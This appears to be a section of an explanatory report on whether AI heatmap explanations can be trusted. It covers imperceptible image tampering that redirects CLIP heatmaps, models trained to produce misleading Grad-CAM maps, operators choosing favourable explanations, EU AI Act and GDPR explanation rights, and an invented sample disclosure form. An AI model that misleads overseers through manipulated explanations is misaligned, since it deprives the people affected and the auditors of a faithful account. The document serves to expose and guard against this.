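### Redirecting a heatmap

The maps in the X-ray audit were poor even without tampering. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) examines deliberate tampering. The researchers altered images in ways people could not notice, which moved the heatmaps of CLIP models towards irrelevant regions without changing the prediction. In one example, CLIP still recognised a bench, but the heatmap had moved from the bench to its surroundings.

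The typical map moved substantially on ImageNet but only slightly on Flickr30k. Babadi and Karimipour measured the overlap between the regions highlighted before and after, where 1 means no change. It ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on the MS-COCO photographs and 0.73 to 0.87 on the Flickr30k photographs. If the two regions are equally large, an overlap of 0.45 means that 62% of the original region is still highlighted, and 0.87 means that 93% is. No probability changed by more than about 0.004 in any of these tests.

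The heatmaps in these experiments show how similar each patch is to a text, whereas CLIP makes its prediction from a single vector for the whole image. The heatmap therefore only partly explains the prediction, which probably makes it easier to change one without changing the other. The result may not carry over to an occlusion map of a model like LLaVA, but it does rule out the common argument that a heatmap must be reliable because the model's answers are.

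In the exam case, the student's expert should compute the map independently from the file that the webcam saved. This guards against an altered picture but not an altered model. Babadi and Karimipour cite earlier work that trained image classifiers to produce misleading Grad-CAM maps, which would mislead the expert too. Hiding the highlighted region is a better check against both problems. If somebody has moved the bright spot onto the wall behind the student, covering that part of the wall will probably leave the model's answer unchanged.

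### When the two sides want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) go further in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, arguing that such explanations are unsuitable whenever the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. They do not object to using these explanations when everyone wants the same thing, as in debugging and scientific research. Their main example of opposing interests is a bank that has refused someone a loan. The bank expects the customer to use the explanation against it, so it has no reason to choose a revealing one.

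They argue that the bank doesn't even have to cheat, because many explanations of the same decision are equally defensible. They applied four standard explanation methods to one person's data and one model that predicts income, and got clearly different rankings of the 12 inputs. For a typical credit-risk model with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 ways per person to complete the sentence "you would have got the loan if…".

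The bank can also choose between models. On medical data, two models that agreed on 94% of cases gave different explanations even when they made the same prediction. Some methods compare the person with a reference group, and changing that group can shift nearly all the importance from one input to another.

Bordt and colleagues worked with tables of data, but people who draw heatmaps have the same freedom to choose methods and settings. Combining three attention or gradient methods, eight ranges of layers and three colour cut-offs gives 72 maps of one answer. Choosing a different baseline image is like choosing a different reference group.

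They then consider an examiner who wants to check the explanations. If the examiner can't query the system, there is no way to tell whether an explanation has anything to do with it. But they write that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless", because the examiner might as well test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing error rates between groups of people.

The first half of this argument seems right, and is a good reason to reject a heatmap that only its maker can compute. The second half is too strong. As Bordt and colleagues acknowledge, many explanations of one decision can coexist because the methods measure different things. The student's expert can still test whether covering a particular object with grey changes the answer to no.

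Direct tests also don't answer every question. Comparing error rates over 10,000 students could show that the model flags left-handed people too often, which no single heatmap could. But it wouldn't explain why the model flagged this particular student, while editing her own picture might. An examiner with a limited number of runs also has to decide what to test first, and a specific claim from the university is a reasonable place to start. If the claim is false, that is evidence about the university as well as the model.

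The university can choose a claim that is true but leaves out the important part. The answer may depend on both the object in the student's hand and the poor light in her room, and checking the claim about the object won't reveal the effect of the light. So an examiner should test the university's claim and then run tests of their own. Bordt and colleagues would probably accept this, because they allow that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods and care mainly that the examiner designs and runs them. For a closed model, *AnswerMap* is one such method.

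Many cases fall between the two extremes. Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree", and a hospital and its supplier both want correct diagnoses. But their interests differ while the supplier is trying to sell the model, or after a patient has been harmed. The hospital should then treat the supplier's heatmaps much as the student treats the university's.

### What European law requires

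Two groups of rules for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act could affect heatmaps. Articles 13 and 14 concern the system's design, and Article 86 concerns the people it affects. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". Annex III lists high-risk uses, including some in education, employment and credit. Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as machinery and, as the National Law Review notes, medical devices.

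*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The table lists the duties with their current dates. It also includes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to information about automated decisions.

| Rule | Who owes it to whom | What it requires | Applies from | Heatmap required? |
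|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Enough transparency to interpret the output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly provider, for the people who oversee the system | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | Same dates | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | Clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below | No |
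| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation that decides how to use the data, to the person concerned | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Already applies | No |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* has the amended dates next to the wording, which leaves the type of transparency open. A provider could comply with written instructions, examples of typical errors or a display. For products under Annex I, the Omnibus also lets the Commission limit requirements where other EU law already gives equivalent protection, so the duty for medical devices could end up narrower.

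Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to mentioning displays. As adopted in 2024, it requires that the people who oversee a system can interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. It also warns against relying too much on the output. It doesn't require evidence that an interpretation tool improves oversight, and the results from clinicians who saw heatmaps from biased models are a reason to ask for it.

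Article 86 is the one that could help the student. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's copy of the amended text, it covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from any system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that monitor students for cheating but generally not those that read chest X-rays, so a patient whose X-ray a model misread would usually have to rely on other law.

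It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet, and a court may have to decide. *Article 113*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this wording it already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part. A university could argue that its exam software won't legally be high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody has a right to an explanation of it before then. A student could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too.

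BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 of the EU AI Act must let people challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 doesn't include those words, but EU judges have already read a similar purpose into the GDPR.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found that she couldn't afford it. The credit company later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that the main purpose of this right was to let her contest the decision.

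The word "actually" makes this close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A plausible explanation of some other calculation wouldn't meet it. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, and the Court ruled out simply handing over a complex formula or describing every step. A raw attention map from layer 19 would probably fail for the same reason. The company can't use its system's complexity as an excuse.

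The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. For a decision about a picture, the nearest equivalent is to describe the effect of an edit, such as "with a calculator in your hand instead of this object, the model would have answered no". Occlusion and image editing are much closer to this than an attention heatmap is. Recital 58 of the GDPR recommends "visualisation" where appropriate, but only to make information easier to understand.

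The student might still not get enough information to check the explanation herself. The Austrian court asked about this because it feared that companies could otherwise give false explanations. The Court of Justice ruled that national law can't impose a general ban on access to trade secrets, and that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. In such cases, the authority or court may be the only one able to rerun a map, and it would need the same records as the student's expert.

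The GDPR right that the Court interpreted applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so if an exam officer seriously reviews every flag, the student may have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act instead.

### A disclosure form

None of these rules specifies what should accompany a heatmap. The form below covers the requirements from the start of this section in about one page. It uses the student's case, and all the entries are invented. The model is LLaVA-1.5-7B. The 640 by 480 webcam picture is padded to a square, so the picture fills 18 of the grid's 24 rows. These rows are divided into 48 blocks of 3 by 3 patches.

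| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and the model's role | The university voided an exam paper. The model flagged the picture, and an exam officer confirmed the flag. |
| Claim | The answer "yes" depended on the object in the student's right hand. |
| Who made the map | The software supplier, which the university pays. An expert chosen by the student recomputed it from the original file and got the same scores. |
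| Model and input | LLaVA-1.5-7B, unmodified; fingerprints of the model and image files attached. Question: "Is the student using a phone?" Answer: "yes", with a margin of 2.1 over "no". |
| Method | Occlusion of 48 blocks, 49 runs. Grey filler, repeated with blur. |
| Drawing | White fixed at zero, full colour at a fall of 4 in the margin; no smoothing, no cut-off, padding marked. |
| Maps made for this case | Two, both attached. The supplier fixed the settings before the exam. |
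| Test on this picture | Hiding the two blocks over the object lowers the margin from 2.1 to −1.4, and the answer becomes "no". Hiding the same shape in 20 other places changes the answer once. |
| Replacement test | With a calculator in place of the object, the answer is still "yes" (margin 1.6). |
| Test on similar pictures | In 200 other exam pictures, hiding the highest-scoring area changed 61% of answers (95% interval 54% to 67%). Hiding the same shape elsewhere changed 9% (6% to 14%). |
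| Known errors | The model answered "yes" for 33 of 150 pictures of students with a calculator and no phone (22%). |
| Scope | The map concerns one answer. It doesn't show whether the object is a phone or whether the model treats all students alike. |
| How to challenge it | The university keeps the model and the picture for two years and will run up to 50 edited pictures that the student submits. |

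In this example the university's claim is true. The answer did depend on the object, the map comes from a sound method, and an independent expert got the same result. But the replacement test and the list of known errors help the student more than the university, because they show that the model also answers "yes" when the object is a calculator. If the university had sent only the heatmap, she would have seen accurately what the model relied on but would not have known that it often confuses the two.
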